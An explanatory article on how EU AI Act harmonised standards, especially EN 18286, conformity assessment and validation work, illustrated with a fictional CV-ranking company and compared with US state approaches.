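# AI safety standards as compliance requirements: how readiness is measured and what regulators expect before a system is validated

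## What it means to comply with an AI safety standard

An AI safety standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance for an AI product, the process of building it, or the organisation behind it. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but lawmakers rely on standards because a statute can require a system to be accurate without providing a way to check, and a committee of engineers can supply one. The European Union relied on standards in its AI Act of 2024, much as it had earlier for medical devices. A company complies if it can show somebody else that it has met the stated requirements. It can do this without having built a safe system, and vice versa.

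Larkfield, a fictional company with forty employees, has one product, a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. Its engineers think the tool is ready. They have tested it for months and it beats the accuracy target they set, but no outside body has tested it. The company's lawyers cannot prove that it is ready, because half the test results are in engineers' private notebooks and nobody recorded which version of the tool produced them.

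### What the law requires of the tool

*prEN 18286* (2025) defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated and obligatory". It is the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, so the final wording may differ. A legal requirement is one that comes from a law, and Larkfield's first job is to find out which legal requirements apply to it.

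The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *Employment* page of worked examples includes a matching and ranking tool almost identical to Larkfield's. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters can override the rankings, because the scores are still the main input to their decision. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that only extracts information from CVs into a searchable database, or to one that schedules interviews. Larkfield could therefore avoid most of the burden by removing the ranking, but it would have little left to sell. None of this guidance is definitive, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are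 not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A high-risk system has to meet what EU lawyers call essential requirements, which cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An essential requirement sets the result but leaves the technical solution open, so the Act obliges Larkfield to make its tool accurate without naming a percentage or a test. A standard can specify how to measure accuracy or what a test report must contain. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for tools of this kind, under the amending regulation whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

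### Verification and validation

Engineers and auditors use these two words more strictly than most people do, and this difference causes much of the disagreement inside Larkfield.

CEN-CENELEC defines verification as confirmation "through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Validation is verification where those requirements "are adequate for an intended purpose". In the draft's example, a laboratory with a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water must validate it separately before using it on human blood serum, because even a procedure that is flawless for water may not work on blood.

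Suppose Larkfield's engineers set a target for the tool to agree with a panel of experienced recruiters at least 90% of the time on whether an applicant deserves an interview. They test it on 10,000 old applications to software companies. Larkfield then sells the tool to a hospital that is hiring nurses, many of whom took years out to raise children. Larkfield and the figures below are invented.

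| Applicants | Tool agrees with panel | Share of test set | Share of hospital's applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbroken career | 94% | 95% | 60% |
| Career gap of a year or more | 61% | 5% | 40% |

On the test set, overall agreement is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 61%, or about 92%. The tool passes verification. On the hospital's applicants it is 0.60 × 94% + 0.40 × 61%, or about 81%, well short of the target. The software hasn't changed, and neither have its error rates for each group. Only the mix of people has. (Even the 81% is flattering, since the tool misjudges nearly four in ten of the applicants with a career gap. A target for the average applicant was probably the wrong target to begin with.)

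Testing a high-risk system on data that doesn't fit its intended use is a legal problem as well as a commercial one. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, requires training and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom customers will use the system, and take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting. A test set drawn from software companies does not obviously meet these requirements for a tool sold to hospitals.

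The validation required therefore depends on the intended purpose, which the engineers do not control alone. *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition of the Act defines the intended purpose to include what the provider (the organisation that develops the system and markets it under its own name) states in its promotional and sales materials. If Larkfield's website offers shortlists "for any role in any sector", the marketing department has widened what the engineers must validate. The easiest fix might be to sell the tool only for software hiring and to write that limit into the instructions, the contract and the website. Larkfield would still have to consider the hospital's use, because CEN-CENELEC also expects test plans to cover misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee.

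The same draft requires the provider to complete validation before the system goes on the market, following a written plan that sets numerical limits or other suitable criteria for passing. In the draft's recruitment example, the provider needs to consult workers and their representatives to learn which effects to look for, and a nurses' union would quite likely have raised career gaps.

The word "validated" causes confusion because engineers and lawyers can both use it correctly and mean different things. Larkfield's engineers may well say they have "validated" the model, meaning that they measured it on validation data. In machine learning and in the Act's definitions, validation data is used to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings, while testing data is used for a separate, independent evaluation before release. CEN-CENELEC adds a note to its definition to distinguish validation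 data from validation as a procedure.

### Conformity assessment, audits and nonconformities

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a product meets its requirements. The Act's definition covers the essential requirements for high-risk systems. The definition in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, is broader and also covers processes, persons and organisations.

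The lack of any outside test is legally the least of Larkfield's three problems. Under *Article 43* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, providers of recruitment tools assess themselves through internal control, without a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. Larkfield must check that its quality management system (its policies, roles, procedures and records for staying compliant) satisfies the Act, and examine the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the essential requirements. A company selling biometric systems needs a notified body if it has not applied the relevant European standards in full, or if none exist. The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment tools later.

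Self-assessment changes who judges the evidence first, but not the essential requirements. An authority can still ask for the documentation, so the missing test records matter more to Larkfield than the lack of an outside tester.

An audit is a systematic, independent process for gathering evidence and judging objectively how far it meets a set of criteria, which can come from a law, a standard or a contract. Larkfield can use its own staff for an internal audit, if they are independent enough of the work under review, or hire someone to do it. The hospital could audit Larkfield as a customer, and a certification body could do so as a third party with no stake in the sale. An audit can contribute to a conformity assessment, but many audits have no legal role.

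A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. CEN-CENELEC expects test procedures to be reproducible, with the test conditions set out. Larkfield's engineers did not record which version they tested, so they have a nonconformity even if every result was correct. But the 61% figure does not breach Larkfield's own specification, which sets only a target for the average. A flaw counts as a nonconformity only if it breaches a requirement that was written down beforehand. A bad product can therefore pass an audit with fewer nonconformities than a good one.

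### Management, systems and models

Standards for AI govern different kinds of thing, and buyers who see a certificate often misjudge which one it covers.

Some standards govern how an organisation manages its work. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. An auditor who certifies Larkfield against it examines the company's responsibilities, policies and processes. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this focus on organisational practice with the AI Act's focus on how individual systems are developed and deployed. BSI, the British standards body, promotes certification to ISO/IEC 42001 but acknowledges that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation". The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the standard's goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management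 system that the Act requires. This mismatch is part of the reason for EN 18286.

EN 18286 is closer to the law, but its subject is still management. The draft requires quality management documentation common to all the provider's systems and separate technical documentation for each system. Its table matching clauses to articles of the Act omits the articles that set the substantive requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy. When a notified body is involved, *Annex VII* in the European Commission's edition of the Act requires it to examine the management system and the technical documentation separately.

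Larkfield could therefore hold a valid management certificate and still sell a tool that misjudges nurses. The certificate is some evidence that the tool works, since a company with a working validation process is more likely to have noticed the problem. But the evidence is weak, because the company can follow that process exactly as written and still validate the tool against the wrong target. A good tool is no stronger evidence of good management. It might be the work of two talented people who keep no records, and a customer cannot tell from its present accuracy what will happen when they leave.

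Larkfield built its tool on a general-purpose AI model, a language model from a large developer. The Act treats such models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, separately from the systems that others build with them. The model's developer has its own duties, with codes of practice that companies can use to meet them. But validation requires an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to validate it against. The developer may have tested thoroughly whether the model helps with cyberattacks but never checked how it reads a nurse's CV. Evidence that Larkfield's tool ranks nurses fairly would not show whether the underlying model is safe when others use it.

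Larkfield can ask the model's supplier for help. Under the 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Larkfield can use what it receives in its assessment, but it must still do the assessment itself.

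A statement of conformity, such as a certificate, conveys assurance that requirements have been met but does not by itself provide a legal guarantee, whatever it certifies. Gaia-X's *Attestation* page quotes this point from ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment.

### Missing practice, missing evidence, missing standard

A compliance gap is the difference between what an organisation can prove it does and what an outside standard or law requires. These gaps have different causes and need different remedies, though companies tend to speak of "the gap" as if it were one quantity. Larkfield's tests for bias are an example.

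Nobody at Larkfield ever checked how the tool treats applicants with disabilities, although the Commission mentions their exclusion as a danger in its example of a ranking tool. Better paperwork won't fix this, because somebody still has to design the test, find suitable data and probably change the tool.

The engineers did compare results for men and women and corrected the difference they found, but the notebook recording this work has since disappeared. Verification means confirmation through objective evidence, so the tool is unverified on this point however well the engineers remember the result. They will have to repeat the test on a version they can identify and keep the output. An outsider can't tell this case from the previous one, and even insiders should be a little suspicious of it, because the check may have been narrower than they remember.

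Companies also have to decide what either test should look like and how to manage any bias it finds. In October 2025 the European standard on managing bias was still a draft, as were those on risk management, dataset quality and accuracy. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard as the first to appear in support of the Act. A company can do careful work and record all of it, and still have no agreed standard to measure it against. When EU lawmakers amended the Act, they wrote in the recitals that the late arrival of standards was one reason compliance had proved harder than expected (Council of the EU, 2026).

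Once a legal requirement applies, providers must meet it even if no standard exists. CEN-CENELEC notes that legislators write essential requirements so that compliance can be assessed without harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests to support a law. A provider may instead use another standard or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and develops its own technical approach from an in-depth risk assessment. Such a provider has more to justify, since it must document its measures, explain why it chose them, and supply objective evidence that they meet each essential requirement. Larkfield would have to explain why its method for measuring bias is reasonable, whereas a company with a published standard to follow could mostly cite the relevant clause.

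EU legislators first pass broad requirements, and the Commission then asks the standards bodies to specify the details. Once the Commission has cited a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes the provider meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. The provider turns the standard's clauses into procedures, tests and records. An auditor, or the provider itself, then compares those records with the clauses. Public authorities can demand the records and act on what they find, including by imposing sanctions.

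## How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Larkfield does not have to follow EN 18286, the new quality management standard, but it probably will. The European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives any company that follows it an advantage in an argument with a regulator. American states, buyers and courts also attach consequences to voluntary standards, but in quite different ways.

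### From a request to the Official Journal

The EU has split product law between essential requirements and standards since 1985. The European Commission starts by sending a formal request to one or more of three private standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the final AI Act was published, so the drafters began work on requirements that legislators were still negotiating. In 2025 the Commission replaced this request with one that refers to the Act as passed.

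Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months.

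Once the committee has a full draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment. The draft of EN 18286 reached this stage on 30 October 2025. A formal vote normally follows, but to save time, CEN and CENELEC have agreed to let drafts skip it after a positive result at the enquiry, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that EN 18286 still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026.

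A published standard still has no special status under the Act. The Commission must first assess it, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard's requirements must be coherent with EU law without interpreting it, and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and any tests must be reproducible. The requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. EN 18286 fits this last criterion badly, since a quality management standard is mostly about the company. The Commission approved it anyway, presumably because the Act requires providers to have a quality management system.

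If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, the decision for EN 18286 is Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026. A provider could gain a presumption of conformity by following the standard only from that date.

### What the presumption changes

Under the presumption, once Larkfield has shown that it followed EN 18286, it no longer has to argue that its quality management system complies, and a regulator who doubts the system has to find evidence against it. Larkfield's legal obligations stay the same, and it still needs its records to show that it followed the standard.

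A manufacturer that relies on a cited standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements that the standard covers, so Larkfield cannot use EN 18286 to show that the tool is accurate. The Commission's statement to the Ombudsman that such manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant" is therefore too strong.

A regulator can also rebut the presumption. If the Commission eventually cites a standard on accuracy and Larkfield follows every clause, the regulator can still obtain the hospital's figures for applicants with a career gap and act on them as evidence that the tool falls short of the Act.

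In such a case the standard itself may be at fault, so the Act requires national authorities to state whether they attribute a failure to shortcomings in a harmonised standard. The European Parliament or a member state can also lodge a formal objection to a cited standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal would end the presumption for every company that relied on the standard, including those whose products have caused no problems.

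The presumption has less weight in private disputes. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about crushed stone that an Irish supplier sold to a builder, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. But it also held that the presumption did not determine whether the stone was fit for purpose under Irish sales law. A hospital that sued Larkfield over bad shortlists could probably make a similar argument.

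For some regulated products, following a standard is closer to compulsory. EU toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Under the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose toy contains high-risk AI can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. EN 18286 covers none of those requirements, so a manufacturer that wants to assess such a toy itself has to wait for other standards.

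### When the Commission can write the rules itself

In place of a standard, the Commission can adopt a common specification, a set of technical requirements that it issues by its own legal act. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this only if the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request for a standard, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that departs from the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none likely to appear there within a reasonable time.

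A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a company that departs from it has more to prove, because it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specification.

CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so one of the conditions for common specifications is already met. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write, but following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity. Neither does following the code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission had still not requested any standards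 for those models by October 2026.

### One standard in three and a half years

The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the history of the missed deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the postponement dates.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
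| 22 May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI systems |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the second, which the Commission had set only in June |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 begins to give a presumption of conformity |
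| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products |

The regulation enacting the postponement is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal. The Parliament's research service says legislators adopted it on 29 May, but that cannot be right, because the Council of the EU dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and its own decision to 29 June.

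The rules for listed uses had been due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. Without the postponement, Larkfield would have come under the high-risk rules ten weeks before the first standard had any legal effect. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the bans on certain practices and the duties on general-purpose models still apply, and most transparency duties began in August 2026 as planned.

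As of October 2026, every other standard in the Commission's request was still in development. Longterm Wiki lists their subjects as risk management, dataset governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. These standards would help Larkfield find out whether the tool treats nurses fairly.

In February 2025, well before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, and the Commission reported problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together. The problems of fit may have taken the longest to fix, because closing a gap between two standards can mean reopening both.

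The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and its sector's product law together. These are supposed to build on standards already in the Official Journal, of which there is one so far.

### Systems already on the market

A system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. According to the 2026 regulation, this grace period covers every copy of the same type and model. If Larkfield lawfully sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2029 without a conformity assessment. But under the 2024 Act, high-risk systems intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design did not change.

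The rule suits machines better than software. A lift of a given model stays much the same for years, but Larkfield might update its tool every fortnight. The regulation's recitals first make the exemption depend on the design remaining "unchanged" and then apply the full Act after a "significant change". They do not cover small changes, whether one or forty in a row.

Larkfield also has an incentive not to improve the tool. Retraining it to rank nurses properly might count as a significant change, and the company would then have to meet every high-risk requirement. Leaving the tool as it is would add no obligations under the Act, though other laws, including those on discrimination, would still apply. A provider that cares mainly about compliance costs could reasonably decide to release early and improve little.

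### Whether the postponement was justified

The case for delay depends heavily on the company. Without standards, Larkfield could still have assessed itself, but it would have been harder and more expensive. Companies that sell biometric systems would have needed an outside assessor, and member states were late in setting up the arrangements for this. If the rules had begun in August 2026, some of these companies might have had no lawful way to sell a new product, however good it was.

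Cost was the other main argument. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Maria Niestadt's briefing for the Parliament's research service, reports the Commission's estimate that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Loosening the duty to train staff in AI would save more, about €223 million. The Commission had originally put the maximum cost of the Act at €10,000 per company, but it now accepted that some costs could be higher.

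The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, though some of the groups it consulted disagreed. It therefore estimated what businesses would save but not how the delay would harm people judged by high-risk systems. An applicant whom Larkfield's tool wrongly ranks last in early 2027, for example, loses whatever protection the original date would have given. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay, and other civil society groups opposed reopening the Act at all. Small businesses that answered the Commission's consultation asked mainly for guidance and simpler compliance, and were less interested in changing the law.

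Legislators also had to choose whether the rules for listed uses would begin on a fixed date or one that depended on when standards were ready. The Commission had proposed that they begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, but no later than 2 December 2027. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start date to depend on the availability of standards. Telecommunications companies asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates, which the final regulation uses.

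The fixed dates were probably the better choice. Companies can plan around them, and a floating date would have given any company on the drafting committee that wanted more time a reason to work slowly. The disadvantage is that the rules will begin in December 2027 even if the standards on accuracy and data are unfinished. Under the recitals, the Commission should have support ready in time, but nothing in the regulation postpones the rules if it doesn't.

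On balance, some delay was reasonable, mainly because the assessors were not ready. The grace period is harder to defend. Sixteen extra months give companies more time to prepare, but also more time to release systems that may never have to meet the rules.

### How American law uses standards

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Official Journal citation for AI. Some states instead offer a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised framework. These states usually refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

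The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. One of the Act's defences protects a company that both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised risk framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify as such a framework. Larkfield might not need the defence, because the Act bans discriminatory AI only when somebody develops or deploys it with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and Larkfield's tool misjudges nurses by accident.

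Colorado's position is less settled. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI was much closer to the EU's and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and cured a violation and that it complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then worked on a narrower replacement. Larkfield should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 defence.

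These defences are easier to create than the European presumption because no official has to review a standard clause by clause. They are also vaguer, since the NIST framework describes good practice but has no pass mark. A company and a state attorney general could therefore argue over whether the company had "substantially" complied. A European provider, by contrast, knows which document counts and which legal requirements it covers.

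A buyer can make a standard binding without any statute. If a hospital group's contract requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a supplier that loses its certificate breaches the contract. Government agencies have more of this influence than most buyers. Under 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, federal agencies are to test high-impact AI before they use it and to assess its effects, and they can pass these requirements on to their suppliers.

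Courts can also use standards. Someone suing a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a judge or jury may treat a published standard as evidence of what careful companies do. But the evidence isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm their crews would have heard about on working radios. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held the owners liable anyway because a whole industry can be careless. Larkfield could likewise follow the NIST framework and still lose if the plaintiff showed that an inexpensive and obvious test would have revealed the problem with career gaps.

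### The dispute over who writes the details

NIST is a public agency and publishes its framework free of charge. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that hold the copyright in their standards, which national standards bodies sell. This arrangement attracted little public attention while harmonised standards dealt mostly with the safety of products such as lifts and toys. The AI standards also concern discrimination and other fundamental rights, and critics argue that a private committee should not decide such matters.

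In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. In Larkfield's case, for example, a standard on bias might require equal error rates for men and women, or equal chances of reaching the shortlist, and a tool often cannot satisfy both. An engineer can calculate the effects of each choice, but choosing between them is a question of fairness. Under the Commission's checklist, drafters must not interpret the law and must also leave no room for arbitrary choices, but they can hardly do both when the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

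The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It responded that the request to CEN and CENELEC called for an inclusive process and expertise in fundamental rights.

Defenders of the system reply that somebody has to write the tests, and that few people in public office know how. An article in The European Files argues that bringing all the parties together produces a single interpretation of the law, and notes that CEN and CENELEC coordinate with the international standards bodies. The Commission adds that companies can reasonably help write the standards because they are most of the users. These are good reasons to include industry but weaker reasons to let it dominate, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

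Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 78 of the committee's 143 members (about 55%) represented companies or consultancies, while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each. The Commission cites a survey from within the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

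The two counts are closer than they seem. The campaigners' figures leave 45% for everybody outside companies and consultancies, and the survey puts a similar mixture above 50%. The same person might be counted as an independent expert in one and a consultant in the other. The clearest difference is in how they present civil society, which the Commission combines with several larger groups and the campaigners report separately.

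Numbers are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on the quality management and risk standards. ANEC, the consumers' representative, has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But the trade unions' confederation receives an average of only €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in all fields, while Microsoft can afford to send an engineer to every meeting for years.

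Outsiders cannot check much of this. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating bodies, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who else attended or whom they represent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even its own officials can see only which national body appointed each expert.

Access to finished standards has improved. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for two non-profit organisations that had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. By this reasoning, EN 18286 has been open to such requests since October 2026, but the drafts on bias and accuracy and the minutes of the meetings that produced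 them are not. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court has not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

Delay weakens a common argument for the system, that a committee can move faster than a parliament. Legislators needed about three years for the whole AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to the final text in July 2024. CEN and CENELEC needed longer than that to get one standard into the Official Journal, though they spent the first year without a final law to work from. A common specification would leave a public institution answerable for the text, but the Commission would still have to find the expertise, and it would probably ask many of the same companies for advice.

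Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. She opened an inquiry that September and, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, quoted the Commission as saying that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce. She found this hard to reconcile with the judgment in *James Elliott Construction*, which requires the Commission to monitor those bodies' work in detail. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but still denied having any power to interfere with technical content.

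Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she thought transparency needed work. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), and she has encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open.

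Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN or CENELEC. The Commission has some leverage because it writes the requests, helps fund the standards bodies and decides which standards to cite. If it uses that leverage soon, the public could still see how the committee settles the standards on bias and accuracy.

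## What the first European AI Act standard requires a provider to prove

Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a documented quality management system, and EN 18286 sets out what the quality management system must contain. A provider that follows the standard produces a chain of records linking an article of the law to test results for a particular version of a product. An outsider should be able to follow the chain in either direction.

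National standards bodies sell the final text, so the clause numbers and requirements below come from the free draft of October 2025. BSI's description of the published standard covers the same subjects in much the same order. The certification company SGS also lists a compliance strategy, data governance, and verification and validation in *EN 18286* (2026).

Neither description gives the wording, but other sources point to two changes. The draft addressed any organisation that provides AI systems, while the final standard is "primarily intended" for providers of high-risk systems, according to the scope reproduced by iTeh Standards. The clause numbering has probably changed too. The BSI webinar slides *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) cite clauses up to 8.9 and 9.7, whereas the draft stops at 8.7 and 9.6. Anyone citing a clause number in a contract should take it from the purchased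 text.

In the draft standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the presumption of conformity depends on the "shall" clauses. For example, a provider has to keep its test results, but it does not have to set up a confidential channel for staff to raise concerns, although the draft describes one in detail.

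### Turning "appropriate" into a number

Suppose Larkfield builds version 3.0 of its tool for hospitals and defines the intended purpose as ranking applicants for nursing posts. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The table traces this requirement through the draft, with clause numbers in brackets. Larkfield's decisions and figures are fictional.

| Step | What Larkfield does about accuracy | Record it keeps |
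| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the law (4.2) | Finds the accuracy requirement in Article 15 | Register of legal requirements |
| Compliance strategy (4.4) | Finds no cited standard on accuracy and chooses its own method | Strategy, with reasons for the method |
| System requirement (8.3) | Sets a minimum level of agreement with expert recruiters | Written requirement and signed review |
| Specification (8.3) | States how the tool must treat career breaks | Specification in the technical documentation |
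| Verification (8.4.1) | Tests the tool against the specification | Test plan, results and conclusions |
| Validation (8.4.2) | Tests the tool on real nursing applications | Validation plan, results and conclusions |
| Documentation (8.7, 9.1) | Links all the results to version 3.0 | Technical documentation and instructions for use |
| Monitoring (9.4) | Measures agreement again every quarter | Monitoring plan and quarterly figures |
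| Correction (9.6) | Finds and removes the cause of any shortfall | Nonconformity report and a later check on the fix |

Writing the system requirement is the hardest step because it means replacing "appropriate" with something a tester can check. CEN-CENELEC requires system requirements to be complete, unambiguous, consistent with one another, and possible to verify or validate. A requirement such as "accurate for all applicants" would fail at least two of these criteria.

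Larkfield instead writes that the tool must agree with a panel of experienced nurse recruiters, on whether an applicant deserves an interview, in at least 90% of cases. It adds a condition for applicants with a career gap of a year or more and for applicants without one. In each group, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 85%. (A confidence interval is a range around the measured figure that allows for luck in who ended up in the sample.)

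The condition on groups comes from Larkfield's risk management process, which identified career gaps as a danger. The draft standard requires a provider to include such findings in its system requirements. Before release, someone at Larkfield must also review the requirements and record that they cover what the law requires and that the tool can meet them.

The specification describes the system at a level closer to the code. Larkfield's includes a rule that two CVs differing only in a career break must score within 2 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

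### Testing under clause 8.4

To verify the tool against its specification, Larkfield takes 1,000 CVs and makes a copy of each with an eighteen-month break added, leaving the total years of nursing unchanged. Its test plan requires at least 98% of the pairs to score within 2 points, and 985 pairs do. The tool passes, but nobody has yet learnt whether it picks good nurses. (The draft's cross-reference from verification to the specification leads to a clause that does not exist, presumably a slip that the final version corrects.)

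To meet the requirement for reproducible tests, Larkfield records the version of its tool, the version of the language model inside it, the exact file of CVs and the date. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so Larkfield also records the settings that control this variation and how many times it ran each CV through the tool.

For validation, Larkfield's plan calls for 2,000 past applications for nursing posts, in the proportions that hospitals receive.

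| Applicants | Number | Agreement with panel | Lower end of 95% interval | Limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbroken career | 1,200 | 94% | 92.7% | 85% | Pass |
| Career gap of a year or more | 800 | 87% | 84.7% | 85% | Fail |
| All | 2,000 | 91.2% | Not used | 90% | Pass |

For applicants with a gap, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 800), or about 2.3 points. The tool misses the limit by 0.3 points.

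Larkfield will be tempted to reinterpret the limit by dropping the confidence interval and declaring a pass, since the measured 87% is above 85%. It could also keep adding applicants. About 300 more with a career gap would narrow the interval enough if agreement stayed at 87%. A larger sample is fine if Larkfield plans it in advance, but stopping as soon as the figures look good makes a pass by chance more likely.

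The draft requires a plan that contains numerical limits or other suitable measures for accepting the test results. It does not explicitly say that a provider must set its limits before running the test, but this is implied, because a limit chosen afterwards would not have been part of the plan. The draft also requires version control for documents, so an auditor can usually check whether the limits were set before the test.

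Larkfield retrains the tool and tests it on new applications, because the engineers have already studied the failures in the old ones. Agreement for 800 applicants with a career gap is now 90%, and the lower end of the confidence interval is 87.9%, so the tool passes. Larkfield keeps the failed result in its records, along with what it did in response.

Validation must also account for the instructions for use. If they allow a hospital to upload scanned paper CVs, a test that uses only clean digital files doesn't cover everything Larkfield is selling.

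The timing could be the most expensive part of clause 8.4. Providers must finish validation before release, even for modifications that are not substantial. A company that updates its tool every fortnight would need 26 validations a year. Larkfield can automate most of the work, but it will probably release fewer updates.

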